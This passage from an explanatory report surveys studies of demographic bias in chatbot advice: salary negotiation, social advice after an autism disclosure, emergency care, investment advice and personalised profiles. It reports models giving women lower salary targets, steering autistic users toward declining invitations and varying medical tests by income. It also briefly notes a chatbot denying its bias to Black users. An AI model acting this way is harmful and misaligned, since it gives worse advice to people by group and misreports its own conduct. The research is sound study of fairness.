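If both names got each kind of project half the time, each probability would be 25% and the score would be zero. For Ashley and Anthony, the chance that she gets education and he gets engineering is about 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%. The chance of the reverse is 0.5 × 0.05, or 2.5%. If the judge considered every such pair harmful, the score would be 45%.

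OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) found that users' names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some areas with older models. Requests to write a story had the highest rate. It found no significant difference in the quality of answers, including their accuracy.

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward the kinds of answers they want. Eloundou and colleagues report that this second stage greatly reduces the bias. Of the six models they tested, the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had the highest rate of harmful stereotypes, and the newer ones all stayed below 1% on every task. OpenAI has since made the test part of its standard evaluations.

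These rates are more trustworthy for gender than for race. GPT-4o's ratings matched those of human raters on the direction of a gender stereotype 90% of the time, but only 42% of the time when comparing answers for Hispanic and White users. The method also tends to miss small differences that recur in every answer. The judge had instructions to disregard minor differences, and two salary recommendations a few thousand dollars apart would hardly look like a stereotype, even though the advice is biased if women nearly always get the lower one.

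### Salary negotiation

In the first experiment of *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent 6,000 open-ended requests for help negotiating a job offer. The user was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, in one of three occupations. Men received higher salary recommendations than women in all six combinations of age and occupation, by $2,408 on average. If the whole difference carried over into pay, with annual raises of 3%, it would cost a woman about $27,600 over ten years.

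The second experiment used 80,000 requests and signalled gender only through a first name and matching pronouns. All four models recommended higher salaries for men. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915, and smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini are much more recent than the models in the studies of neighbourhoods and of ChatGPT users' names, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer ones.

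Weeber and colleagues, by contrast, found that names in a model's standing instructions rarely changed its advice significantly. Pronouns indicate gender more clearly than names do, and 20,000 requests per model can reveal differences that a smaller test could not distinguish from chance.

The models also ranked 25 things that a candidate might negotiate. The odds of giving remote or hybrid work a higher priority were 2.3 times as great for women as for men, and the figure for parental leave was similar. The models emphasised stock options and help with relocation more for men. The open-ended answers showed the same pattern. Advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support, and advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement. None of the requests mentioned children or the candidate's priorities.

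To check whether this followed traditional roles, the researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each of the 25 items with a caregiver or a breadwinner. The more strongly people linked an item with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (an absolute correlation of 0.71).

Women may on average value flexible work more than men do, and the models may have learned this difference. Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preference is statistical discrimination even when the average is correct. They also cite evidence that the gap between men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms shrinks when people see the long-term cost in pay. Recommending flexible hours without mentioning that cost may therefore satisfy a preference that better information would change.

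The defence is weaker still for salary. Even if every woman preferred flexible hours, that wouldn't change what an employer would pay a candidate with given qualifications for a given job. The study didn't test whether people follow the advice, so the effect on actual pay is unknown. The study also used only American jobs and names typical of White Americans.

### Inequality that an identity swap would miss

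An audit that changes only the stated identity can also underestimate demographic inequality. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) studied whose posts a model recommends, rather than how it treats the person asking. They used 10,000 posts by 1,000 users of the social network X who had reported their demographics in a survey. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google repeatedly chose 10 posts from sets of 100.

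Given only the text, the models still favoured some groups. Authors aged 65 or over wrote a larger share of the recommended posts than of the rejected ones, by 3.5 percentage points. For authors aged 25 to 34, the share was 2.7 points smaller, and Black authors were under-represented by 1.6 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Adding the authors' demographics changed little when the models already had the text and figures such as likes and followers.

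Much of the age difference probably comes from subject matter. The models strongly favoured news and social issues, which accounted for 15% of posts by people aged 18 to 24 and 49% of posts by people over 65. Controlling for topic, length, tone and similar features reduced the demographic differences by a median of 33%. The rest could come from language features that the researchers didn't measure.

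An audit that changed an author's stated age but kept the post the same would therefore find almost no difference, even though older authors still got more attention. The same can happen with advice, as it did when younger people received lower salary recommendations because of their chats about job hunting.

The instruction also affects which authors the models favour. When Pagan and colleagues asked for controversial posts, the models favoured older authors by 11.5 points, but when they asked for popular ones, the models slightly favoured younger authors. Asking for serious news gives the models a reason to show a reader more posts by older people, but asking only for recommendations does not.

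### Social advice after disclosing autism

People sometimes disclose a condition because they want different advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users say they are autistic, using 345,000 responses from six models.

The researchers began with 12 documented stereotypes, such as that autistic people are introverted or uninterested in romance. For each one, they wrote a dilemma with two reasonable options and had the models produce 120 variations. In one of the original dilemmas, colleagues have invited the user for drinks, but the user feels drained after a long day. Before testing the effect of autism, the researchers checked that each dilemma measured what they intended by comparing the advice for a user who claimed the stereotypical trait ("I have poor social skills") with the advice for one who claimed the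 opposite. The trait made a significant difference in 64 of 72 combinations of model and stereotype.

Saying "I am autistic" made a significant difference in 36 of the 72 cases. The largest effect was on advice about social invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining them 74.4% of the time when the user disclosed autism and 15.5% of the time when the user didn't. On average, disclosure made the six models 2.4 times as likely to recommend declining, but Haiku raises that average, and the ratio for the other five was between about 1.7 and 2.1. The two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B, were near the low end of that range.

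Disclosing autism also made most models more likely to recommend familiar choices over new ones, advise against confronting someone and discourage dating. Petrova (2026) reports in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* that one model advised against romance nearly 70% of the time after a disclosure.

Stereotypical traits such as "introverted" or "obsessive" often changed the advice most in different dilemmas from those where autism did, and the average correlation between the two effects was no higher than 0.33 for any model. The models were therefore not just treating "autistic" as a synonym for these traits. Wohn and colleagues suggest that the models may also be treating autism as an illness, or tailoring their advice to what autistic people supposedly want to hear.

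The models tested were already older ones when the study appeared, and they had to choose one of two options. In a normal conversation, a chatbot could suggest going for half an hour. The advice given to users who disclosed nothing also isn't a neutral standard. Haiku recommended accepting 84.5% of the time, even though the original dilemma described an exhausted person.

### Emergency medicine

An audit has a firmer standard for emergency care than for social invitations, because doctors can often agree on what a patient needs, while only the user can say which option was better for an invitation. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each model received every case in 32 versions with the same clinical details. One version had no sociodemographic label, and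 the other 31 each added a label such as the patient's race, income, housing situation or sexual orientation. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs, or about six per model for each version of a case.

The labels changed the recommended care. Models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often when the patient was labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental-health assessment six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as having a high income, and often recommended only basic tests or none for those labelled as having a low or middle income.

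Extra care can harm patients. A CT scan exposes them to radiation, and an unnecessary psychiatric assessment can distract from a physical illness. If the models recommend more scans for rich patients than for poor ones, they could be overtesting the rich, undertesting the poor or both. Omar and colleagues therefore compared the recommendations with doctors' judgments as well as with the models' answers to the unlabelled cases. They concluded that clinical reasoning didn't justify differences of this size.

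An income label could still be useful for discussing cost, since a patient who has to pay for a scan may want to know about cheaper alternatives. But the doctor first needs to know whether the scan is necessary, which doesn't depend on the patient's income.

Results from one medical task don't carry over reliably to another. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested eight models on 12 sets of tasks, adding identities to clinical exam questions and to messages from people who might be in a mental-health crisis. They scored the results from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning that demographics had less effect. The table shows five of the models.

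| Model | Clinical questions | Mental-health risk | Film recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

GPT-4.1 was the most consistent of the eight models on films and the least consistent on mental-health risk, so a developer who had tested it only on recommendations would have been badly misled. Mekky and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are fairer in medicine, but they tested only one, o4-mini. On the clinical questions, a high score means only that accuracy changed little with the patient's identity, so a model that was equally inaccurate for everyone could also score high.

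None of these medical results comes from the newest models. The informal 2026 test of chest symptoms used newer models, but it was too small and too easy to supply the missing evidence.

### Measuring the overlap between two lists

A recommendation list has no single number like a salary to compare, so researchers often measure how many items two lists share. The Jaccard similarity of lists A and B is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of different items on either:

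J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose a chatbot recommends ten films to a man and ten to a woman, and four films appear on both lists. Together the lists contain 10 + 10 − 4 = 16 different films, so their similarity is 4/16, or 0.25. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0. When lists partly overlap, the score is lower than the fraction of films they share. Lists that share nine of their ten films score 9/11, or 0.82, and lists that share five score 5/15, or 0.33.

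A score of 0.25 means little without a comparison. Chatbots vary their answers, so the lists from two identical requests by the same person might share only six films, which gives 6/14, or 0.43. The effect of gender would then be the fall from 0.43 to 0.25, not from 1. The score also doesn't depend on order, so it stays the same when a film moves from first place to tenth. Replacing one thriller with another lowers the score as much as replacing a thriller with a romance.

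HALF uses Jaccard similarity to test whether film recommendations stay consistent across user profiles, so a low overlap counts against the model. A test of personalisation would measure whether the users liked the films. Suppose two users would each enjoy five films from a common list of ten but eight from a tailored list, and the two tailored lists have only four films in common. Tailoring would then clearly improve the personalisation score but lower the fairness score.

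Now suppose the man enjoys eight of his films, but the woman enjoys only three of hers because the chatbot replaced science fiction with romances. The overlap is still 0.25. The score shows that the lists differ but not whether either user is worse off. A system can also get a perfect score by giving everyone the list that suits its default user.

### Telling bias from personalisation

There is probably no general rule for how much difference is fair. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that fairness depends on context, and that for systems with so many uses one can specify what companies should do to promote fairness but not what a fair outcome is. In a particular case, though, four questions go a long way:

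1. Does the attribute change what the right answer is?
2. Did the user offer it for this purpose?
3. Does the advice withhold options that the user would otherwise have seen?
4. Does the user know that the attribute influenced the advice?

If the attribute has no bearing on the right answer, the difference is bias, whatever the answers to the other questions. A salary recommendation that is $15,915 lower because the candidate is called Emily would still be bad advice if the chatbot openly gave her name as the reason. The same is true of recommending a CT scan based on the patient's income. By contrast, a doctor should consider a pregnancy test for a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain and not for a man.

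Salary negotiation is a harder case because some employers may react worse to a woman who asks for more money, which would make her gender relevant to how she negotiates. But if a model lowers her target without telling her, she can't choose how much risk to take. It could instead recommend the same target it would give a man, explain the possible reaction and let her decide.

When an attribute is only a proxy for a preference, it matters whether the user offered it. A student who asks a chatbot to keep in mind that she is Black may want to hear about historically Black universities, but one who mentions volunteering for a charity in a Black neighbourhood may not even be Black. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a model should use identity only when the user wants it to, and otherwise fall back on neutral assumptions. Neutral assumptions are hard to achieve, because in their own results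 the answers to users who revealed nothing already favoured White users. A better fallback would be a varied list, or a question about what the student is looking for.

Permission to use a demographic attribute also doesn't justify narrowing the user's options. Adding two historically Black universities to a list of ten gives a student more to consider if the chatbot explains why they are there and offers to show others, but replacing all ten removes options she never rejected. Removing options is especially serious in housing because lenders and officials in American cities long confined minority residents to certain areas. Moving an item down a list is milder than omitting it, but few people negotiate 25 separate terms of a job offer, so putting a term near the bottom may have the same effect as leaving it out.

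Users never see the advice given to other people, so disclosure helps them notice a problem they would otherwise miss. Asking the chatbot afterwards is unreliable, as its denials to Black users show. A system could instead run the same request with and without the identity and show the user both answers. This would reveal the identity's effect on the advice, although a single pair of answers could also differ by chance.

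### What autistic users made of the advice

Wohn and colleagues showed examples of their results to 11 autistic adults. One participant was furious that a model had discouraged a user from asking someone out, and said such advice could do real harm. Another thought the same answer "kind of makes sense". A third welcomed the caution because they didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". A fourth said of the advice, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you."

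The same recommendation can be useful personalisation for one autistic user and a stereotype for another. Someone who finds a noisy bar exhausting has a good reason to stay at home after a long day, while someone who is lonely and merely nervous may have a better reason to go. Some participants also found the cautious advice helpful in one situation and patronising in another.

The users in the experiment all volunteered that they were autistic, which seemed to permit the model to use the information but didn't explain how they wanted it used. One person may want reassurance about staying in, while another may want practical help with going out. Several participants preferred to describe relevant traits or needs instead of using the label. Most participants, including some who had strongly criticised the answers, still said they would disclose their autism when asking for relationship advice,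 so they evidently didn't want the model to ignore it.

The experiment forced the models to choose one option, so it can't show whether they would otherwise have withheld options. In practice, a model that only advises staying at home does withhold them. It could easily mention a short visit, a quieter venue or a message to a colleague suggesting lunch, without information about which kind of autistic person is asking.

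The interviews raise a more serious problem for disclosure. When participants first saw charts of how disclosing autism changed the recommendations, many assumed the reasoning was condescending. Some judged the advice more kindly after reading a model's explanation, which stressed the user's comfort. The explanation may have corrected an unfair first impression, but it may also have made a stereotype sound considerate, and a model can produce an equally fluent reason for either recommendation. A user who learns that disclosing autism raised the rate of "decline" from 15.5% to 74.4% can judge the advice better than one who reads only the model's reasons.

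The disagreement among the eleven participants shows that no fixed adjustment for autism would suit everyone. Eleven interviews can't establish how many autistic people hold each view, though, and the participants were reacting to examples the researchers had picked, not to answers to their own questions. One participant suggested asking the same question with and without the disclosure and comparing the answers. Others wanted a form for entering their own traits and goals, or a temporary mode in which the chatbot would use the information once and then forget it. All of these take some effort from the user. For an invitation to drinks, it would probably work as well if the chatbot asked a single question, such as whether the user would like to go if they had more energy.

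## Financial advice: what people ask and what the model assumes

In most counterfactual audits, researchers write the requests themselves, so they can measure what a model assumes about a user but not what users choose to tell it. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues studied both. They asked 1,000 American adults to write to a chatbot about their money, then simulated the life of someone who followed the model's advice every year from age 22.

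Each participant wrote three messages. The first described their finances, the second asked how much to spend over the coming year, and the third asked how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words and the questions 27. About a third of the descriptions contained no numbers, so the model often had to advise people without knowing what they earned or owned.

### Simulating a lifetime of advice

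The simulation follows 1,000 artificial people who start with no savings, retire at 65 and die by 90. Pay rises, job losses and investment returns occur at random, at rates based on American data. Every year, each person goes through four steps:

1. The simulation picks messages by a survey participant of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
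2. GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer, with no memory of earlier years.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into dollar amounts to spend and to put into safe assets such as bonds, diversified share funds, individual companies' shares, and other risky assets such as gold and cryptocurrency.
4. The year's random events determine the person's job, income and savings at the start of the next year.

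One 25-year-old participant, for example, wanted to go out more without sacrificing savings. The simulation gave this participant's messages to a simulated 26-year-old who earned $68,810 and had saved $24,380. GPT-5.2 suggested keeping three to six months of essential spending in reserve, investing 15–25% of pay and opening a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini turned this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, most of it in share funds. A year later, the simulated person had $43,310.

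Choukhmane and colleagues compared the results with what participants said they did with their own money, and with life-cycle theory, economists' standard account of how to spread spending over a lifetime. According to the theory, people do best by keeping their standard of living fairly steady, which means saving while they earn well and drawing on their savings when they lose a job or retire. They should also own a broad mix of shares, but fewer as they get older, because they have fewer years of future pay to fall back on. The researchers computed the best choices under the theory for the same simulated people, facing the same random events.

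### Good principles and crude rules

A third of the participants owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000. In the simulation, nearly everyone owned shares, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. The simulated people held about 65% of their savings in shares on average, compared with about 30% for the participants, and their percentage fell after the age of about 45. Almost all the money they held in shares was in diversified funds.

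Much of the improvement comes from following the advice every year for decades. A single round of advice, applied to the participants' actual finances, would raise their average holding of shares by only about five percentage points. The simulation also leaves out housing, insurance and debt management, and it assumes that people follow the advice they receive, which many won't.

The advice was weaker on the details. Almost a third of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%. In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, in line with a popular rule of thumb. Under life-cycle theory, almost everyone would withdraw more, so the simulated retirees lived more frugally than they needed to.

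Economists measure patience with a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's well-being relative to this year's. It is normally slightly below 1. To reproduce the savings that GPT-5.2 recommended, the researchers had to set it at 1.034, which would mean caring more about next year than about this one. They suggest that high savings targets might make sense if people usually save less than advised.

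The clearest failure came after job loss, when income fell by roughly half and recommended spending fell by a similar percentage, even though the simulated people had substantial savings. Under life-cycle theory, their spending would barely have fallen. Some caution is reasonable when nobody knows how long unemployment will last, but GPT-5.2 had recommended that the same people build an emergency fund, and its advice after they lost their jobs left that fund largely unused.

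Part of the problem was what participants wrote. When the researchers replaced their messages with a structured request that gave full financial details and mentioned life-cycle planning, spending fell less after job loss and recovered sooner, and the discount factor dropped to 0.99. Even with the structured request, GPT-5.2 usually advised people where to put new savings but not to rebalance, which means selling some of what has risen in value to restore the intended mix. Given the participants' own messages, Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra showed the same strengths and weaknesses as GPT-5.2.

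### Wealth gaps between groups

Choukhmane and colleagues then repeated the simulation using messages from one group of participants at a time. The random events stayed the same, so any difference in wealth came from the messages and GPT-5.2's replies to them.

| Whose messages | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong | People who got all five right | $46,000 lower (4.1%) | Fewer shares |
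| People who had not used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 lower (5.7%) | Less saving |
| Women | Men | $60,000 lower (4.1%) | Fewer shares |

The percentages seem to come from a separate calculation using the logarithm of wealth, which would explain why $46,000 and $60,000 both appear as 4.1%.

Stanford GSB, the business school where de Silva works, reports that people with low financial literacy gave less information about their situation and so received less personalised advice. The largest gap was between people who had used AI for financial advice before and people who hadn't. This doesn't prove that practice leads to better advice, because people who already consult a chatbot about money may be more interested in saving.

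### Splitting the gender gap

Women's messages led to fewer shares either because women wrote different things or because GPT-5.2 treated women differently. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of participants' prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. A message by a woman was therefore as likely to carry the male label as the female one. They then estimated

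Y = β_D × (a woman wrote it) + β_S × (the label says "woman") + group average + error

Y is that year's change in the percentage of savings held in diversified share funds. The group average limits the comparison to simulated people of similar age, income and employment status. β_D measures the effect of what women write ("demand"), estimated at −0.96 percentage points, and β_S measures the effect of the label on the model's advice ("supply"), estimated at −0.54 percentage points.

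Suppose a man's message with a male label leads to 60% of savings in diversified funds. The other combinations would then give these results:

| | "I am a man" | "I am a woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 60.00% | 59.46% |
| Written by a woman | 59.04% | 58.50% |

Only the label changes across a row, and only the writer changes down a column. The writing accounts for 0.96 points (64%) of the total 1.50-point gap, and the label accounts for the other 0.54 (36%). Adding these figures assumes that the label has the same effect on messages by men and by women.

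The label has a small effect, moving $540 out of share funds for someone with $100,000. A user couldn't detect this by asking twice, because the advice varies too much from one answer to the next. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the recommended percentage in shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about twelve times the effect of the label. Across millions of users this random variation averages out, but the difference between men and women remains.

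The split applies to one year's advice, so it doesn't mean that a third of the $60,000 gap at age 60 comes from unequal treatment. It also measures GPT-5.2's response to an explicit statement of gender, while the original messages may have only hinted at it. For individual shares, cryptocurrency and similar assets, the label had no effect, and the whole gap came from what people wrote.

Men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt, credit unions and certificates of deposit, which are fixed-term savings accounts. These topics stayed in the messages after the simulation had replaced the figures for age, income and savings. The differences may reflect a preference for safety or different circumstances, such as debts to pay off. But a woman who asks only about deposits may know little about stocks, rather than have decided against them. "Demand"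 therefore covers both informed choices and gaps in knowledge, and the experiment can't separate them.

The researchers ran the same test with race. Labelling a message "I am Black" instead of "I am White" changed the recommended percentage in diversified funds by 0.03 points, and "I am Asian" changed it by −0.16 points. Neither effect was statistically significant, although the margin of error for the Asian label included an effect almost as large as the gender label's. Differences in what people wrote raised the percentage by 0.66 points for Black writers and lowered it by 0.65 points for Asian writers, compared with White writers.

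Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more strictly against treating people differently by race than by gender. They add that such training would teach a model to respond carefully to an explicit statement such as "I am Black". Names and dialect might still affect the advice.

### Gender gaps in other models

The effect of gender extends beyond GPT-5.2. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, sent 33 models from five companies requests that differed only in the word "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into share funds. The gap appeared across companies, in older and newer models, and in simple and complex ones. It shrank when the researchers gave more information about the investor but didn't disappear.

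That pattern suggests that models use gender partly to fill in missing details, and they can do so even when users don't state their gender. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024), in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, held 2,400 conversations with GPT-4 in which only a stereotypically male or female profession hinted at the user's gender. The advice to users with stereotypically female professions was less risky and focused more on preventing losses. A profession can also suggest income and job security, so gender may not explain the whole difference.

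When the request already contains the important facts, the effect of gender can be too small to detect. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) tested GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 on 1,000 invented investors, five times each. Each profile gave the investor's risk tolerance, goal, income, years until they needed the money, gender, ethnicity and other details. The models chose between portfolios with 30%, 60% and 90% in shares. Risk tolerance and the time available affected all three models' choices most. Only Claude's choices varied with gender, and only Gemini's varied with ethnicity, being slightly more cautious for investors who weren't White.

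This is encouraging, but the test could easily miss a gap the size Foltyn and Olsson found. The portfolios were 30 points apart, so a slight leaning towards safety often wouldn't change the choice. Also, few people give a chatbot such a complete profile.

Human advisers aren't neutral. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) used data from 27,000 meetings between clients and advisers at a large German bank. The advisers were more likely to recommend the bank's own expensive funds to women and to give men a rebate on sales fees. They seem to have treated gender as a sign of how much a client knew about finance. On average, the female clients did know less about finance and were less sensitive to price, so the assumption had some basis, but the advisers used it to sell women worse products. A chatbot that recommends a cheap index fund with slightly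 too few shares may well serve a woman better than such an adviser.

### What GPT-4o assumed about people in India

A model can also assume how much money a user has. For *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Mahajan (2026) asked GPT-4o, now an old model, for advice for invented people in India and collected 31,734 responses. The profiles gave each person's gender and varied in details such as age, education and employment. One set added the person's district and another their caste. GPT-4o had to give advice and estimate the person's wealth, savings and monthly income, both now and after following the advice.

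The profiles didn't say what anyone owned, so all these figures are the model's own estimates, with no true values to check them against. The table shows "total resources", Mahajan's sum of the three estimates, in thousands of rupees. The last two columns show how much higher the figure was for men.

| Profiles | Women, mean | Men, mean | Gap in means | Gap in medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, before advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 60.1% | 8.0% |
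| Gender, after advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 46.8% | 20.0% |
| Gender and caste, before advice | 111.4 | 189.2 | 69.9% | 0% |
| Gender and caste, after advice | 199.2 | 297.7 | 49.4% | 15.4% |
| Gender and district, before advice | 23.0 | 23.6 | 2.5% | 0% |
| Gender and district, after advice | 70.2 | 75.7 | 7.9% | 15.4% |

The 60.1% gap is a difference in means, which a few very large estimates can inflate. GPT-4o projected great wealth for some people, especially older men. The median man had only 8% more than the median woman before the advice and 20% more after it, so GPT-4o also projected that its advice would benefit men more.

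Mahajan argues that the gap is much smaller in the district profiles because the model relies less on gender when a profile includes the person's district. But everyone in those profiles appears to have been 25, while ages in the other profiles ranged from 18 to 70. Among 25-year-olds in the profiles without districts, the median gap was zero before the advice and 6.7% after it. Age could therefore explain much of the district's apparent effect.

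Caste had a clearer effect. Indian governments classify some historically disadvantaged communities as Other Backward Classes, Scheduled Castes or Scheduled Tribes, and everyone else is in the "General" category. GPT-4o's projections of total resources after the advice were about 73,000 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes than for the General category, 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes. Profiles that didn't mention caste got about the same projections as General ones.

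These projections broadly match the direction of real inequalities in India, so they are plausible guesses about groups but a poor basis for advising someone who knows what she owns. In one of Mahajan's examples, GPT-4o suggested a small monthly mutual fund investment to a man and a recurring deposit or post office savings scheme to a woman. Such contrasts were less common than the examples suggest. In the set without caste or district, words such as "stock", "trading" and "crypto" appeared in 53% of answers for men and 49% of those for women, a difference that could be due to chance.

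Some differences by caste may be useful. The answers mentioned government schemes for 34% of General profiles and 71% of Scheduled Caste profiles, and some Indian schemes do reserve benefits for disadvantaged groups. A user could miss out on money if the model ignored this. The model can tell her about a scheme she qualifies for without assuming that she is poor or leaving out the mutual fund.

AI models can mention local conditions without adapting their advice to them. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, put the same investment problem to leading models for 21 countries, in each country's language. The explanations referred to local circumstances, but the recommended portfolios were nearly identical across countries. The portfolios depended more on which model gave the advice than on where the household lived.

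### When a lower percentage in shares is a mistake

A simple model by the economist Robert Merton shows where gender could enter the calculation. The best percentage to hold in shares is

(expected return on shares − return on safe assets) / (γ × σ²)

where σ measures how much the return on shares varies and γ measures how much the investor dislikes risk. If shares return 4 percentage points more than safe assets on average, σ is 18% and γ is 2, the answer is 0.04 / (2 × 0.0324), or about 62%. For a more cautious investor with a γ of 3, it is 41%.

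Gender isn't in the formula, so it can matter only as a proxy for something else, such as risk aversion. The gap across the 33 models is 1.8 points, and raising γ from 2 to about 2.06 would lower the answer by that much. No questionnaire could measure one person's risk aversion that precisely, and gender is a much cruder guide to it.

If a request already states the investor's finances, plans and tolerance for risk, and changing "man" to "woman" still lowers the percentage in shares, the difference is an error. The test doesn't show which answer is wrong, so the advice to men isn't automatically the right standard for women. It may be too risky. Men's messages, for example, led to slightly more investment in individual shares, cryptocurrency and similar assets, which the life-cycle benchmark avoids entirely.

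A lower percentage can also be right for someone with expensive debt, an insecure job or a short deadline like the flat-buyer's. Some of these circumstances are more common among women, but a chatbot can ask about each of them directly. Women's longer average life expectancy is more closely tied to gender itself, but needing savings to last longer is hardly a reason to give up growth.

Finally, a woman may understand her options and still prefer safety. She should then expect to have less money at 60, but she avoids losses that would trouble her more than they would other investors. Part of the $60,000 gap may therefore reflect advice that suited the people who asked for it. That depends on how well they understood how much money they were likely to give up, as it does when a model steers women towards flexible hours in salary negotiations. If a woman asks only about deposits, a chatbot can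 explain what shares have historically gained and lost, and ask how she would feel about a 20% fall. It should do the same for a man who asks only about cryptocurrency.

### ChatGPT with access to bank accounts

Chatbots increasingly don't have to guess what users own. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets American users connect accounts from more than 12,000 financial institutions. ChatGPT can then read their balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it can't see full account numbers or move money. OpenAI released the feature to Pro subscribers in May 2026 and to Plus subscribers in June.

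Users can also tell ChatGPT about things that don't appear in their accounts, such as a loan from their parents or a plan to buy a car. ChatGPT can save these as "financial memories", which it uses only in conversations about money. Users can view and delete them.

Giving a model more data doesn't guarantee that it will use it well. *One Advisor for the Whole World?* found that models failed to account for a household's assets and debts even when the request stated them. OpenAI's own demonstration has a similar problem. A user who earns $110,000 asks for help saving a little more, and ChatGPT lists the user's spending from February 1 to May 9, including about $1,620 on dining, $1,250 on shopping and $1,450 on transport. It proposes monthly limits of $450, $300 and $400 respectively, and projects that they will save the user a total of $550 a month.

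Those sums cover a little over three months, so the user was spending about $500 a month on dining, $390 on shopping and $450 on transport. Keeping to the limits would save about $190 a month, but ChatGPT recommends automatically transferring $500 a month to savings, which could leave the user short. The plan looks more trustworthy than general tips because it contains the user's own figures, and few people would check the arithmetic.

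OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to develop a test of financial advice. The feature's default model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, scored 79 out of 100, but this overall score doesn't show whether men and women with the same accounts get the same advice. Connected accounts could reduce the need to use gender as a proxy for income or wealth, but they don't directly reveal how much risk someone wants to take. Payments to a clothes shop, a church or a clinic can also provide new clues to someone's gender, religion or health.

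Users who change their minds have to delete the information in more than one place. After they disconnect an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but financial details in past conversations remain until the user deletes those conversations. Financial memories have separate controls on the Finances page. Temporary chats don't use connected accounts, so users can easily compare the advice they get with and without them.

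## What personal information does to facts and reasoning

A chatbot's prompt can include a saved profile whatever the user asks. The profile may help with a question about where to live, but the definition of a balance sheet and the evidence on whether a drug works are the same for a student and a retired police officer. If a profile makes those answers worse, the system is less reliable for that user.

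### Accuracy with and without a profile

*PersonaDual* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. Two were general reasoning models, and the other two, both AlignXpert models, had extra training in personalisation. The models answered with no description of the user, with a randomly chosen one, and with one GPT-4o had written to fit the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

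| Model | No description | Unrelated description | Fitting description |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.2% | 34.5% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 44.4% | 38.5% | 47.2% |
| AlignXpert-ICA | 36.8% | 38.5% | 48.0% |
| AlignXpert-PBA | 52.1% | 38.9% | 49.5% |

An unrelated description lowered the two general models' average accuracy by 8.3 percentage points, from 44.8% to 36.5%, so they lost almost a fifth of their correct answers. This drop appears to be the loss of "up to 8%" that Liu and colleagues report. On general-knowledge questions, the general models lost two or three points and the AlignXpert models about seven.

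Relevant descriptions did less damage and sometimes helped. But GPT-4o wrote them from the questions, so they may have contained clues that an ordinary user's profile would lack.

Newer models lost less accuracy in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 on school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, with and without a profile of ten attributes, ranging from age and job to health and emotional state. The largest loss was 4.3%. The paper is unclear on whether this is a relative loss or one in percentage points, but it can't exceed 4.3 points either way.

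### How a user's history could change a fact

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, propose that a model's representations of the user and of facts are entangled. A pattern in the numbers a model computes as it reads can be treated as a direction in space. Adding a user's history shifts the model's activity by

v_u = h(question, history) − h(question)

where h is the activity in a given layer. If this shift were at right angles to the directions the model uses for facts, it could change the tone of an answer without changing its content. Otherwise, part of the shift affects the facts too.

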